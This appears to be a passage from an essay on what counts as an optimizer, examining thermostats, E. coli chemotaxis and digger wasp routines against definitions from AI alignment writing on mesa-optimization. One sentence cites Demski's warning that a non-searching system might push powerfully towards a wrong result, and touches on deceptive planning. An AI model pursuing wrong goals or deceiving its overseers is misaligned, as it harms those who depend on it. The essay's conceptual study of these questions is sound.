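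The essay *On Goal-Models* applies the distinction between control and selection to people. A chief executive keeping a company on course is mostly exercising control, while a student who hopes to become one first has to select a plan. A commenter replied that the student is still exercising control, since he can live through only one career. The commenter's preferred example of selection was a dancer who learns half a dozen dances and performs them all for a coach, who picks the best. By that standard, the predictive controller's choice of schedule is also control, because it never tries the other schedules on the real house. But it generates and scores them in its model, which is enough to meet the strict definition of an optimizer.

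### Whether a thermostat wants anything

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's unsuccessful wartime attempt to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. The paper called behaviour purposeful if it could be interpreted as directed towards a final condition. By this definition, a torpedo that steers towards its target behaves purposefully. A clock doesn't, even though its designer had a purpose, because its hands aren't moving towards any final condition. The paper didn't discuss thermostats, but a thermostat fits the definition because it acts on the gap between the present temperature and a set one.

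Rosenblueth and colleagues also separated predictive from non-predictive feedback. An amoeba follows whatever it is reacting to, while a cat runs towards where the mouse will be. The thermostat's feedback is non-predictive, like the amoeba's. But the cat's kind of prediction isn't necessarily planning, because an animal could extrapolate the mouse's path by a fixed rule without comparing different ways to run. Their scheme doesn't capture this difference because they chose to classify behaviour by a system's inputs and outputs, not its internal organization.

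McCarthy went further and ascribed three beliefs to a thermostat: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He also gave it the goal that the room should be OK, but "no opinion even about whether the heat is on or off". He admitted that nobody needs this language to understand a thermostat and that he was partly trying to provoke people. But he also argued that talk of beliefs can be useful when we don't know a machine's exact state or inner workings, and that thermostats are simple enough to show what such talk involves. The philosopher John Searle, quoted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), called the thermostat claim his all-time favourite among exaggerated claims for computers, though he admired McCarthy's courage.

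Yudkowsky and Soares treat the thermostat as the first step on a continuum of "wantlike" behaviour. A rock rolling downhill isn't on the continuum, though it would be if it kept changing course to avoid getting stuck in ravines. A thermostat steers the temperature into a narrow range under many conditions, which is a little like wanting. Systems further along update a model of the world, predict the consequences of actions and search for good ones. Hubinger and colleagues instead draw a line between optimizers and other systems. A thermostat's dial arguably represents an objective, but the thermostat isn't an optimizer by their definition because it doesn't search for ways to meet that objective.

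The two sides agree about the mechanism, since Yudkowsky and Soares also say that a thermostat doesn't predict or search. The strict definition is better for asking whether a network contains a search, because only one of the two heating controllers meets it. But a system that doesn't meet it can still be dangerous. Demski warns that a system more like a thermostat or a plant might push powerfully towards the wrong result without any internal search, though it wouldn't plan to deceive anyone.

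Another part of the continuum view is that small amounts of imagination and planning give an evolutionary advantage to animals far less intelligent than humans. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if nothing short of a human mind were any more useful than a spider's, mice would have kept spider-sized brains and saved the energy. This is good evidence that larger brains are useful to mice, but weaker evidence that planning is, because the benefit could also come from storing more routines or processing smells better.

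Some useful heating controllers fall between the thermostat and the predictive controller. Schilt and colleagues describe a common one that sets the heat by the outdoor temperature alone. In the example house, it would supply 3.75 kW at 5 °C and 7.5 kW at −10 °C to hold the house at 20 °C without an indoor sensor. It can't correct for anything else, so if sunlight added a steady 1 kW, the house would settle at 24 °C. Adding an indoor sensor would fix that, and neither device needs to predict anything. But even together they wouldn't start heating six hours before the frost, because that requires information about the future and a way to act on it. An engineer could add a fixed rule, such as "heat early if the forecast is below −20 °C", which would get the house through this frost without the system having to search. The rule would need changing for a longer frost or a leakier house, whereas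 the predictive controller would need only the new forecast or the new rate of heat loss.

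## The bacterium: climbing a gradient by runs and tumbles

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* finds food with a feedback rule that a handful of proteins carry out. The bacterium has to swim to a new spot to detect whether the water there has more food, whereas a thermostat can measure changes in a room's temperature from a fixed position.

The bacterium swims by rotating six to eight rigid filaments called flagella. Othmer, Xin and Xue (2013), in *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, describe its two movements, runs and tumbles. When the motors turn counterclockwise, the flagella form a bundle that pushes the cell along a fairly straight run, which lasts about a second on average. When the motors turn clockwise, the bundle flies apart and the cell tumbles in place for about a tenth of a second. The next run goes in a random new direction.

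The cell is too small to compare the water at its front and back. Endres (2026) explains in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* that random jostling turns the cell around before it could measure so slight a difference. Instead, it compares the present with the recent past. If the concentration of an attractant (a chemical it swims towards) has been rising, the cell becomes less likely to tumble and the run goes on longer. If the concentration has been falling, the cell tumbles sooner.

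The cell drifts uphill because its runs up the gradient last longer than its runs down. *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Dufour, Fu and colleagues, 2014) reduces the problem to one dimension, where the average drift is the swimming speed times the difference in duration between up-runs and down-runs, divided by the total time. Suppose a cell swims at 20 micrometres a second, its runs last 1.1 seconds going up and 0.9 going down, and each tumble takes 0.1 seconds. It drifts upwards at 20 × 0.2 / 2.2, or about 1.8 micrometres a second. At that rate, it swims about ten millimetres in nine minutes to gain one millimetre.

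### From receptor to motor

Attractants such as the amino acid aspartate bind to receptors in the cell's membrane. On the inner side of the membrane, the receptors hold CheA, a kinase, which is an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other proteins. When CheA is active, it passes phosphate to a small protein called CheY, which diffuses to the motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise, causing tumbles. Attractant makes CheA less active, which leaves less CheY carrying phosphate and lets the run continue. Another protein, CheZ, constantly removes the phosphate from CheY, so old signals fade quickly.

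With only these parts, a cell in attractant-rich water would hardly ever tumble, even while swimming out of the rich patch, because its CheA activity would stay low. Real cells adapt to a constant concentration. After a sudden modest rise in attractant, according to Othmer and colleagues, the motors' bias toward counterclockwise rotation peaks at 0.4 seconds, falls below normal after one second and returns to normal after about four, although the attractant is still there.

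### Why the activity returns to its resting level

The cell adapts by changing its receptors. An enzyme called CheR attaches small chemical tags, methyl groups, to them, and another called CheB removes the tags. More methyl groups make CheA more active, and an active CheA switches on CheB, which takes methyl groups off again. In the simplest model:

rate of change of methylation = *k* × (resting activity − present activity)

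Methylation stops changing only when activity equals its resting level. The concentration of attractant doesn't appear in the equation, so this is true at any constant concentration. Engineers call this *integral feedback*, because the methylation level is a running total (an integral) of all the past differences between resting and actual activity.

In a toy version, activity equals methylation minus the effect of the attractant. The resting activity is 0.5. Methylation starts at 1.0 and the attractant's effect at 0.5, so the cell is at rest. Then the attractant's effect jumps to 0.7 and activity drops to 0.3. If *k* is 0.2 per second and we update once a second, methylation rises by 0.04 in the first second. Activity recovers to 0.34 after one second, 0.372 after two and about 0.48 after ten. It settles at 0.5 when methylation reaches 1.2.

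If the loop responded only to the size of the present gap, activity would not fully recover. Suppose methylation were always 1.0 plus four times the gap. After the same jump, activity would settle at 0.46 instead of 0.5, because closing the gap would remove the extra methylation needed to hold activity at 0.5. The three standard kinds of negative feedback respond to an error's size, its accumulated total or its rate of change. Quanta Magazine (2019) reports that only integral feedback, which responds to the accumulated total, removes the error completely. The mathematician John Doyle told the magazine that the proof was an old theorem in control theory.

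Activity returns exactly to its earlier level only if the rate of methylation depends on the receptors' activity alone, and not directly on the methylation level or the concentration outside. Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler worked out this condition, according to Clausznitzer, Oleksiuk and colleagues (2010) in *Chemotactic Response and Adaptation Dynamics in Escherichia coli*. If methyl groups in the toy cell also fell off by themselves at 1 percent a second, methylation would have to keep replacing them, and activity would settle at about 0.44. Real cells meet the condition only roughly. Clausznitzer and colleagues found that activity stayed below its earlier level after large additions of attractant. Dufour and colleagues cite measurements of better than 80 percent precision for many of the signals that matter to the cell.

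Methylation takes several seconds to catch up, so it reflects the concentration a little earlier. The receptors' binding reflects the current concentration, and CheA's activity reflects the difference between the two. If the attractant's effect in the toy cell rose steadily by 0.02 a second, methylation would have to rise just as fast, which requires a lasting gap of 0.1. Activity would stay at 0.4 throughout the rise, so low activity indicates that the concentration is rising, not that it is high. The sensor also responds to proportional change, so a 10 percent rise has much the same effect in thin broth as in thick, within the sensor's working range. Banderas, Le Bec and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous and Assisted Control for Synthetic Microbiology*, compare this to the way human senses register relative differences.

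This is feedback control, but where a thermostat keeps a room at the temperature somebody wants, the bacterium's loop returns the activity of its own CheA to a resting level. That level is useful to the cell only because it leaves the sensor ready for the next change. The cell reaches food because methylation lags behind while it swims. If methylation caught up instantly, CheA activity would never leave its resting level and the cell would wander at random.

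### How much information the cell uses

A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. A cell that found out before every tumble whether it was heading up or down would need about one bit per run, or about one bit per second. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, found that real cells get about a hundredth of that in gradients about a centimetre long. (The rate grows with the square of the steepness. By their formula, it is 0.002 bits per second where the concentration changes by a factor of about 2.7 over a centimetre, and 0.035 where it does so over 2.5 millimetres.)

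A bacterium can navigate on so little information because its movement adds up the results of many poor decisions, made one after another. Suppose a walker guesses between two equally likely directions before each step and is right 56 percent of the time. Each guess carries only about 0.01 bits, but after a thousand steps the walker would be 120 steps ahead on average, give or take about 31.

To measure the information, Mattingly and colleagues monitored signalling inside single cells by attaching a red fluorescent tag to CheY and a yellow one to CheZ. When CheY carries phosphate, it binds to CheZ, which brings the tags so close that the yellow one passes energy to the red one and the colour of the light shifts. This method, Förster resonance energy transfer (FRET), shows how active CheA is from moment to moment. The researchers stuck the cells to glass so that swimming wouldn't change the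 input, then flowed attractant past them, changing its concentration in small steps. They recorded how 442 cells responded and how much the activity of 262 cells fluctuated when the attractant level was constant. They also tracked free cells to measure what signals they encounter while swimming and how fast they climb the gradient.

They also derived a speed limit for any cell that swims in this way. This maximum drift speed grows with the square root of the information rate, so four times the information allows twice the speed. At 0.01 bits per second, the limit is about 6 percent of swimming speed. The cells climbed at about 66 ± 5 percent of the limit. In *Information processing constrains how E. coli bacteria navigate chemical gradients*, Fadelli (2022) calls this almost as fast as theoretically possible, which overstates the result. Some shortfall is unavoidable because the ideal response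 depends only on how fast the concentration is changing at this instant, and a real cell has to average over time to estimate that.

### Far from the physical limit

So information limits how fast the cells climb. For nearly fifty years, the usual explanation for why they don't get more of it was a physical limit. Molecules reach the receptors at random, so even a perfect counter would be uncertain of the concentration. In 1977 Howard Berg and Edward Purcell calculated this limit and argued that bacteria come close to it.

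Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues tested the claim in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2025), which *Nature Physics* published in January 2026 as *E. coli chemosensing accuracy is not limited by stochastic molecule arrivals*. In their model, about 120,000 aspartate molecules reach the receptor cluster each second at a concentration of one micromolar, so a one-second count would vary by about 0.3 percent through chance alone. A cell that swims 20 micrometres straight up a centimetre-long gradient meets a rise of only 0.2 percent. Even a cell that counted every arriving molecule would often misjudge whether a single run had taken it up the gradient.

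Real cells do far worse than the perfect counter. Mattingly and colleagues repeated the FRET measurements at three concentrations of aspartate and calculated how accurately anyone could infer the current change in concentration from CheA's activity. In shallow gradients, the activity carried at best about 1.4 percent of the information in the molecule arrivals. The share rose to about 10 percent in the steepest gradient they considered, but only because a poor sensor is good enough when the signal is strong. The main obstacle is noise inside the cell, which makes CheA's activity fluctuate over roughly ten seconds for reasons unrelated to the attractant. By the square-root rule, a cell with 1.4 percent of the information climbs at about an eighth of the speed of an ideal cell that swims the same way.

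A cell's position accumulates many weak inferences about direction, so there is no threshold of run length below which climbing becomes impossible. On this account, Berg and Purcell went wrong by assuming that a cell has to get the direction right within a single run. If it did, runs much shorter than the real ones would make climbing impossible, and the cell would look finely tuned.

Other researchers have called the same system optimal. Technology Networks' *Bacteria Calculate Mathematically Optimal Solutions* describes a 2021 paper by Kento Nakamura and Tetsuya Kobayashi, who found that the best possible noise filter has the same form as the standard biochemical model of *E. coli*'s sensor. The two results are compatible, because a filter can have the right form and still be built from noisy parts. How close the cell comes to optimal depends on what is held fixed. It does fairly well given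 the information in CheA's activity, but badly given the molecules that hit its surface.

Mattingly and colleagues suggest several reasons why selection didn't produce a better sensor. The sensor has to work over a huge range of concentrations. The cell also detects different chemicals with different receptors, and mixing them in one cluster weakens the response to any single chemical. A better sensor might use more energy than its benefits justify, and selection may also favor other abilities, such as staying at a peak once the cell reaches it. Endres adds that cells may not need more information, since in an earlier model fitted to experiments, drift varied by only a few percent across a wide range of noise levels. He also thinks that more detailed biochemical simulations should test the result, which rests mainly on information theory.

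It isn't yet clear which of these explanations is right. Mattingly and colleagues propose looking for individual cells that approach the physical limit. If such cells exist, the bacterium's parts can perform better than they usually do, and either the resources this takes or competing tasks must explain why most cells fall short. By their estimate, even cells in the top 5 percent are only about five times closer to the limit than the typical cell, though this assumes that swimming and sensing vary independently. Showing that a design would be useful and physically possible doesn't show that selection has produced it, and this is as true of planning as of sensors.

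### Is this a search?

A bacterium tries a direction by swimming in it. Each tumble points the cell in a random new direction, and its proteins only affect how long it keeps swimming that way. If the direction turns out badly, the cell soon tumbles again. This looks a lot like a search, but the cell has no model in which to try a direction first, and it doesn't choose among alternatives when it tumbles. Because it does no internal search, the bacterium isn't an optimizer in the strict sense.

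CheA's activity reflects whether the concentration is rising, so it can fairly be described as a score, but only for the direction the cell is already moving in. To choose between two directions, the cell would need scores for both at once, and methylation keeps only a single fading record. The score also isn't a prediction in the relevant sense. The information that Mattingly and colleagues measure in their later paper is, mathematically, information about how the concentration is about to change. But the cell can carry that information without forecasting anything, just as a barometer can carry information about tomorrow's weather.

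The average cell does follow a familiar rule. Jiang, Ouyang and Tu (2010), in *Quantitative Modeling of Escherichia coli Chemotactic Motion in Environments Varying in Space and Time*, found that their simulated cells drifted at a speed proportional to the steepness of an exponential gradient, until the effect levelled off. Mattingly and colleagues measured the same proportionality in real cells in shallow gradients. With position in micrometres, time in seconds and the slope per millimetre, their result amounts to:

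new position ≈ old position + 4.3 × time × slope of log concentration

This is gradient ascent, the training rule from the first section with the sign reversed, but it holds only as an average over many runs. Unlike the training program, an individual bacterium never computes the direction of the slope, and many of its runs go sideways or down.

Following a gradient isn't enough to make the bacterium an optimizer, even though gradient descent is one, because a ball rolling into a valley also follows the local slope. Neither the bacterium nor gradient descent keeps a list of candidates, but Demski's distinction between selection and control separates them. Training is selection because the program can discard any setting of the weights it has scored, while the bacterium's swim is control because the cell has to live in every place it passes through.

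An optimizer and a system that isn't one can follow the same rule for moving. An engineer could write a program that adjusts a list of numbers by runs and tumbles, with a computed score in place of the attractant. That program would be an optimizer because it would be searching through candidates for a high score, even though it moved by the bacterium's rule. To classify a system that climbs a gradient, we need to know what it is moving through and whether it represents the score, because the shape of its path doesn't show whether it is an optimizer.

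The cell also follows its rule when the attractant isn't food. In the 2021 experiments, the bacteria climbed towards methyl-aspartate, a variant of aspartate that they can't metabolize, as Clausznitzer and colleagues note. Presumably selection favoured the response because aspartate itself is useful to the cell. An animal with a world model could learn that a smell no longer led to a meal and plan to go elsewhere, but nothing in the bacterium's chain from receptor to motor compares the attractant with what the cell gets from it.

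### How bacteria cope with new conditions

A bacterium has ways of adjusting besides methylation. *Macromolecular networks and intelligence in microorganisms* separates short-term adaptation, which modifies proteins the cell already has, from longer-term adaptation, which often involves changes in gene expression or mutations. For example, cells switch genes on and off in response to salt or temperature. This lets one cell cope with a range of conditions, but it can only switch on genes it already carries.

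Past conditions can also affect how a cell responds. Researchers followed individual *E. coli* cells as their surroundings alternated between rich and poor nutrients, according to Georgia Tech's *Bacteria Can Learn and Form Memories Without a Brain* (2026). Cells that had been through rapid changes adapted better than cells from stable surroundings, and the memory persisted across generations. Bacteria can therefore learn in some sense, but the researchers observed cells adjusting their growth in light of past conditions, which doesn't require a cell to compare possible actions.

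Genetically identical cells differ a good deal, with adaptation times from 1 to 30 seconds. Dufour and colleagues found in simulations that no single combination of settings does best in every gradient, and they suggest that diversity among cells could benefit the population. A planner would compare the alternatives and pick one, whereas in a bacterial population different cells have different settings, and the gradient determines which cells reach the food first.

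When conditions change in a way that no existing setting or gene can handle, the population depends on mutation. *E. coli* can double in as little as 30 minutes, as Fadelli notes, so one cell can have a million descendants in ten hours if food lasts. If one new cell in a thousand carried a fresh mutation, the last doubling alone would add about 500 new mutants. Most of the mutations would be useless or harmful, but a population of that size can survive them. At this rate, a day spans 48 generations, which would take humans about 960 years at twenty years each.

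Selection can act on chemotaxis itself. Biologists have long selected laboratory strains for it by letting populations migrate together and keeping the cells that migrate well. Cells with less suitable settings fall behind, and the next generation inherits its settings from those that kept up. This works without any cell having to work out what the experimenter wants or how its receptors should change.

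## The digger wasp: how fixed an insect's routine really is

A digger wasp works on a much longer timescale than a bacterium, whose record of the past fades within seconds. She digs a burrow in the sand, paralyses a caterpillar or other insect with her sting, drags it home, lays an egg on it and closes the burrow, so the larva will have fresh food when it hatches days later. For some sixty years, philosophers and computer scientists have used her as the standard example of an animal that only looks as if it knows what it is doing, even though she seems to be planning for a larva that doesn't exist yet.

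### The story and its uses

The engineer Dean Wooldridge told the story of a wasp of the genus *Sphex* in his 1963 book *The Machinery of the Brain*. The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it on the threshold, goes inside to check that all is well, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If somebody moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the threshold and goes in alone again. Wooldridge wrote that this once happened forty times, and that the wasp "never thinks of pulling the cricket straight in".

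If that is how these wasps behave, they clearly follow a fixed routine. Arriving with a cricket triggers an inspection, the end of the inspection triggers dragging, and the wasp never compares alternatives. Wooldridge likened the behaviour to subroutines stored in a computer. Douglas Hofstadter, who writes about minds and machines, quoted the passage in *Scientific American* in 1982 and coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that looks intelligent. Dennett quoted it repeatedly from 1973 onwards and asked whether people might be sphexish too, only less obviously.

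Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to its origin and found that people had used it to support opposite conclusions. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who rejected evolution, first reported the behaviour in 1879 and took it as evidence that insects have instincts but no reason. Wooldridge and Dennett took it as evidence that a mechanism can look intelligent, so human intelligence might be a mechanism too.

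Wooldridge probably got the story from *The Science of Life* (1931), by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells. The same paragraph also reports that an American *Sphex* dragged her prey straight in after it had been moved several times. Wooldridge left out both this result and Fabre's name, so his readers had little chance of checking the story. NC State University's teaching page *Case Study* still presents the rigid version, citing Fabre's experiment as a clear illustration of innate behaviour.

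### What the wasps did

Fabre moved one wasp's cricket about forty times, and she went back into her burrow alone every time. The other wasps he tested in that colony were just as persistent. According to his own account, available in translation from Project Gutenberg, he returned the next year and got the same result from the new generation. In a colony some distance away, however, a wasp seized the cricket by its antennae after two or three moves and dragged it straight into the burrow. Her neighbours did the same, some sooner than others. The next day, at yet another site, the wasps went back in alone every time. Fabre guessed that the difference was hereditary, since young wasps nest where their parents did. He also tried the experiment on a wasp of another genus, *Tachytes*, which persisted however often he repeated it (*More Hunting Wasps*).

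The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a single great golden digger wasp, *Sphex ichneumoneus*, on three days. On the first day, she went back in alone four times and then dragged her grasshopper straight in. She did the same the next day after the Peckhams had moved the grasshopper four times, and on the last day after they had moved it seven times. She broke the routine each day but got no quicker at doing so, which suggests she learned nothing lasting about the experiment.

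Later researchers marked individual wasps and kept more careful records. In 1941 the Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends reported that he could make wasps of one caterpillar-hunting *Ammophila* species repeat the visit up to twenty times before they gave it up. Walter Teschner confirmed that maximum in 1959, but a second species, *Ammophila sabulosa*, repeated the visit only three or four times.

Jane Brockmann's test, published in 1985, was the most systematic. She placed the prey of 31 great golden diggers at fifteen positions in random order, between 2 and 8 centimetres from the entrance, and finally back where the wasp had left it. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, and ten broke the routine by pulling the prey in from one of the other positions. Five stopped searching for the prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons. When Brockmann retested fourteen wasps, four kept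 repeating the visit and five broke the routine.

The loop occurs in some digger wasps but not others, even within one species. Brockmann stopped after fifteen moves, so we can't tell how long her twelve persistent wasps would have continued.

### Does breaking out require insight?

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a wasp that breaks the pattern behaves as though she can learn from experience and has concluded that a policy that failed last time will probably fail again. But they add that she might just be following a higher-level rule about when to skip a step, and that a large cognitive gap between two colonies of one species would be strange.

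Such a rule is easy to write. Suppose a wasp's tendency to inspect starts at 1, each inspection lowers it by a fixed percentage, and she skips the inspection once it is below 0.4. If the tendency falls by 20 percent each time, she inspects five times and then drags the cricket in. If it falls by 5 percent, she inspects 18 times, and if it falls by 2 percent, 46 times. If the tendency also recovers overnight, she will start inspecting again the next day, much as the Peckhams' wasp did.

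Nobody has shown that wasps work like this, but the example shows that changing one number, which could easily vary between colonies, is enough to produce both Fabre's stubborn wasps and his clever ones. Neither kind would need to predict anything. Moving the cricket is therefore a poor test for planning, because staying in the loop shows rigidity in only one situation, and a wasp that leaves may just have a slightly different rule.

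One of Teschner's wasps is harder to explain in this way. She was nesting on a steep sandy slope, where caterpillars often slide away on their own. Six times she brought her caterpillar up to the entrance, turned round and failed to grab it quickly enough. On the seventh attempt she held it by the middle instead of the front, dragged it above the entrance, and braked it with her legs as she turned. Teschner took this as evidence that some individuals can develop new strategies. The wasp may have foreseen that the new grip would work, or she may have varied her movements until one did, and we can't tell which from a single observation.

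### Why inspect the burrow again?

The repeated visit is pointless only if the wasp uses it just to check the burrow and nothing can have changed since the last check. Teschner noticed that some wasps use the visit to turn round. They enter head first, turn inside, come out head first, and then grab the prey and back in with it. To skip the visit, such a wasp would also have to learn to turn at the entrance. Fabre didn't report whether his wasps turned inside, so skipping the visit may have meant giving up a movement they needed.

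Brockmann proposed another use. Prey can easily get stuck when a wasp pulls it in backwards, so she thought that repositioning it and entering the nest again was almost certainly adaptive. Parasites are another reason for caution, and Fabre suspected that the wasp goes in to drive them out. Female great golden diggers sometimes share a nest and fight if they meet inside, according to the Encyclopedia of Life, so a wasp carrying prey has reason to look first.

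Made-up numbers can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose an inspection takes 20 seconds, and one uninspected delivery in fifty goes wrong and delays the wasp by half an hour. Skipping the inspection would then lose the wasp an average of 36 seconds per delivery, so a wasp that always inspects does better. Forty pointless inspections would waste about 13 minutes, but only on the rare day when a naturalist interferes.

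A wasp that remembered her last inspection could do better still by skipping the next one if she had been away for only a few seconds. The benefit would depend on how often prey moves by itself. This does happen, and Brockmann listed six natural reasons why prey might be missing when the wasp comes out. If it happens rarely, there would be little selection for a better rule, but where it happens often, as on Teschner's slope, we might expect wasps to abandon the routine sooner. Teschner didn't compare populations in a way that would test this.

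So the inspection probably has a purpose, but the wasp could carry it out without having a matching goal or representing parasites, jammed prey or the larva's survival.

### Nine nests at once

Keijzer's larger complaint is that the cricket test covers only a tiny part of what digger wasps do. Baerends and his wife found much more impressive behaviour in the same wasps that repeated their visits twenty times. A mother looks after several nests at once and opens each one to inspect it before bringing more food. The couple replaced natural nests with plaster ones so that they could change how many caterpillars she found. She adjusted her later deliveries to what she had seen, and one inspection affected her deliveries through that day and even the next.

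Jeremy Field, Charlie Savill and William Foster (2025), in *Memory and the scheduling of parental care in an insect population in the wild*, studied this kind of care in *Ammophila pubescens* on a heath in Surrey, England. According to the University of Exeter, a mother digs a burrow, puts in one caterpillar and lays an egg on it. Two to seven days later she returns to check whether the larva is alive. If it is, she brings up to eight more caterpillars and seals the nest permanently. If it has died, she lays a new egg and tends that nest after her others.

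A mother can remember the locations of up to nine nests, in bare sand that may hold hundreds belonging to other females. Only 1.5 percent of 1,293 food deliveries, or about 19, went to another female's nest. Brahambhatt (2025) reports in *Wasp Mums Keep Remarkable Mental To-Do List For Multiple Nests* that the mothers weren't misled when researchers swapped the plugs that close the burrows, and that they fed their young in order of age in more than 80 percent of cases. The mothers made more mistakes when they had more offspring to choose between, or when a death had changed the order.

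To test whether mothers account for how much food a larva already has, the researchers swapped caterpillars while mothers were preparing their burrows. Mothers whose offspring got a larger first caterpillar waited longer before bringing more, and used the time to start other offspring. Field said in the university's announcement that wasps can remember where and when they fed their young, "and what they fed them".

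The paper's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Wasp Mothers Juggle Nests with Memory That Rivals Human Scheduling*, instead attributes the delay to the mothers going back to check what the larva needed, rather than relying on memories of the food they had provided when they laid the egg. Mongabay's *A Mother's Day lesson from a digger wasp* (2026) also attributes the delay to a later visit. So the experiment is evidence that the mothers remember places and the order of feeding, but not that they remember the size of a meal. The researchers think mothers may be able to remember more than this but choose to look when it is safe, because the mothers relied on memory when opening the nest would expose the larva to parasites.

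The inspection strongly affects what a mother does next. In *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*, Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues (2026) offered paralysed caterpillars to 277 wild *A. pubescens* at different stages of nesting. Every wasp that was just starting to dig refused, but 30 of 33 accepted once the burrow was ready. Of 25 wasps about to inspect a nest, 22 refused, while 21 of 25 that had just inspected one accepted, though they were often less than a minute further along in the routine.

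A free caterpillar saves a hunting trip, so a wasp that looked ahead might put it by the entrance until she knew whether she needed it. The researchers would have counted that as acceptance, and at most three of the 25 wasps did it. The others ignored the caterpillar or threw it away. Their behavior is only weak evidence that the wasps don't look ahead, because the larva might have been dead or the egg unhatched, and a caterpillar left outside might attract thieves or parasites. But the behavior does fit a routine in which the inspection switches on the response to prey. Oi and colleagues describe the wasps' responses as both fixed and flexible.

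### A rule that keeps the schedule

Remembering nine nests is a real achievement for a small brain, but memory isn't planning. The following rule would produce most of what Field and colleagues observed:

1. Go to the nest with the oldest offspring that still needs feeding.
2. If the larva there is dead, lay a new egg and put the nest last in the queue.
3. If the larva is alive and short of food, bring caterpillars until the nest is full, then seal it.
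4. If it has plenty of food, leave it for now and start a new nest.

The last step need not involve foresight, though it may look as if it does. Oi and colleagues reason that if the oldest larva still has enough to eat, the younger ones should too, so the mother is free to start another. Selection could have favoured wasps that dig after finding a well-stocked nest, without any wasp working this out. The rule needs a memory for places and an order of visits, and its steps depend on what the wasp finds. It is still a fixed routine, because it doesn't involve comparing the predicted results of two schedules.

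A planner might do no better. Suppose a mother can feed one larva at a time and knows when each will run out of food. If any feeding order saves them all, so does always feeding the larva that will run out first. This is because if an order that works puts a less urgent larva just before a more urgent one, the two can be swapped safely. The more urgent larva gets its food sooner, and the other gets its food by the time the more urgent one was originally fed, which is before its own, later deadline. Repeating such swaps puts the whole queue in order of urgency without losing a larva.

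When each larva's first caterpillar is about the same size, older larvae will usually run out of food first, so feeding by age is a good approximation of feeding by need. We therefore can't tell from her young's survival whether a mother compares when each larva will run out or just feeds them in order of age.

To tell rule-following from planning, an experimenter needs a case where following the rule leads to a worse outcome. Suppose that feeding a larva takes a day, and that the older of two larvae has food for two days and the younger for only one. Feeding the older one first leaves the younger one hungry for a day, whereas the reverse order keeps both fed. A mother that inspected both nests and then went straight to the younger larva would not be following age alone. But she could still be following a different rule, to feed the larva whose nest had looked emptier, so the result would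 not show that she had planned.

A stronger test would require the animal to combine facts it had learned separately, in a situation that neither experience nor evolution had prepared it for. Only its first choice would count, because later choices could be habit. Psychologists use related tests on other animals, such as making a familiar food unattractive or offering jumping spiders a detour to prey. Most of the debate about insects has been about navigational shortcuts.

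### Do insects carry a map?

In 1948 the psychologist Edward Tolman proposed that rats find their way with a "cognitive map", an internal representation of how places are laid out. Researchers still dispute whether insects have one. *The cognitive map debate in insects* (Dhein, 2023) describes the leaders of the two camps, Randolf Menzel and Rüdiger Wehner, who trained under the same mentor. In 1990 they agreed that ants and honeybees have no such map, but Menzel later changed his mind about honeybees.

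Dhein finds that the two sides largely agree on what a map would be. Menzel's side holds that an insect combines what it has learned into one map-like representation, which it can consult when deciding where to go. Wehner's side holds that separate processes each produce a direction and the insect follows a weighted combination of them, without locating itself on a map. Such a map would be a world model, which planning requires, so the dispute bears on whether an insect could plan a journey.

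An insect that knows the way from its nest to each of two feeding places could travel directly between them for the first time using much less than a map, though researchers long treated such a shortcut as decisive evidence of one. *The internal maps of insects* (Webb, 2019) explains how. Through *path integration*, the insect keeps a running total of how far it has travelled in each compass direction, which gives it a straight line home. It can also store the total it had at a feeding place, and later steer to remove the difference between that total and its present one.

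Suppose that feeder A is 30 metres east of an ant's nest and feeder B is 40 metres north of it. An ant at A that recalls the stored position of B subtracts its own position from it, which gives 30 metres west and 40 metres north. The ant can then take a 50-metre shortcut north-west that it has never walked before, without considering any other route. Webb's model adds a memory for views, which lets an insect follow familiar scenery, but no knowledge of how places connect.

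Desert ants can take such shortcuts. For *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* (2024), researchers made ants travel in channels that hid any familiar landmarks. The ants still headed directly from one known feeding place to another, so they could only have used path integration. The researchers describe this as the first demonstration of the ability in any insect. Bees also seem to have the necessary memory. In *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee* (2024), Patel, Roberts and colleagues found that walking bumblebees can store several of these directions and distances at once and recall them at a familiar place to get home.

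Menzel thinks a honeybee can change her destination along the way, whereas an ant correcting a forced detour keeps the same one throughout. His *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees* (2023) describes bees released at an unexpected place. They first fly the direction and distance that would normally have taken them to the feeder, and then search. After that, a bee may head for the hive, the real feeder or the place where she was released. The later ant study weakens the contrast, because its ants did travel between two feeding places, but a single shortcut doesn't reproduce the whole sequence Menzel describes.

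Other specialists remain unpersuaded. Thirteen of them, including Webb, published a 2014 letter titled *Still no convincing evidence for cognitive map use by honeybees*. James Gould had reported in 1986 that honeybees took new shortcuts between two feeding sites, but other researchers could reproduce this only when landmarks at one site were visible from the other, so the bees could have simply flown towards something they saw.

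The shortcut test has given weak results even with the animals that inspired it. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (2026) pools experiments that used Tolman's design, in which animals learn a roundabout path to food and then choose among many new paths. Only about 17 percent of the studies found a significant preference for the shortcut. Tolman's original maze also had a bright light directly behind the food, so his rats may have been heading for the light.

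Webb suggests looking for evidence the simpler model can't explain, such as an insect using a familiar view to correct its running total, or noticing that the two disagree. Either would suggest that the insect has linked what it sees to positions on a map. This still wouldn't show that the insect plans, because an animal could use a map to find one direction and follow it without considering others.

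Her model even allows an insect to choose the nearest of its stored places. This would come close to the strict definition of an optimizer, because the insect would be comparing places by a score. But the score would be a straight-line distance, and the insect wouldn't predict what would happen along the way.

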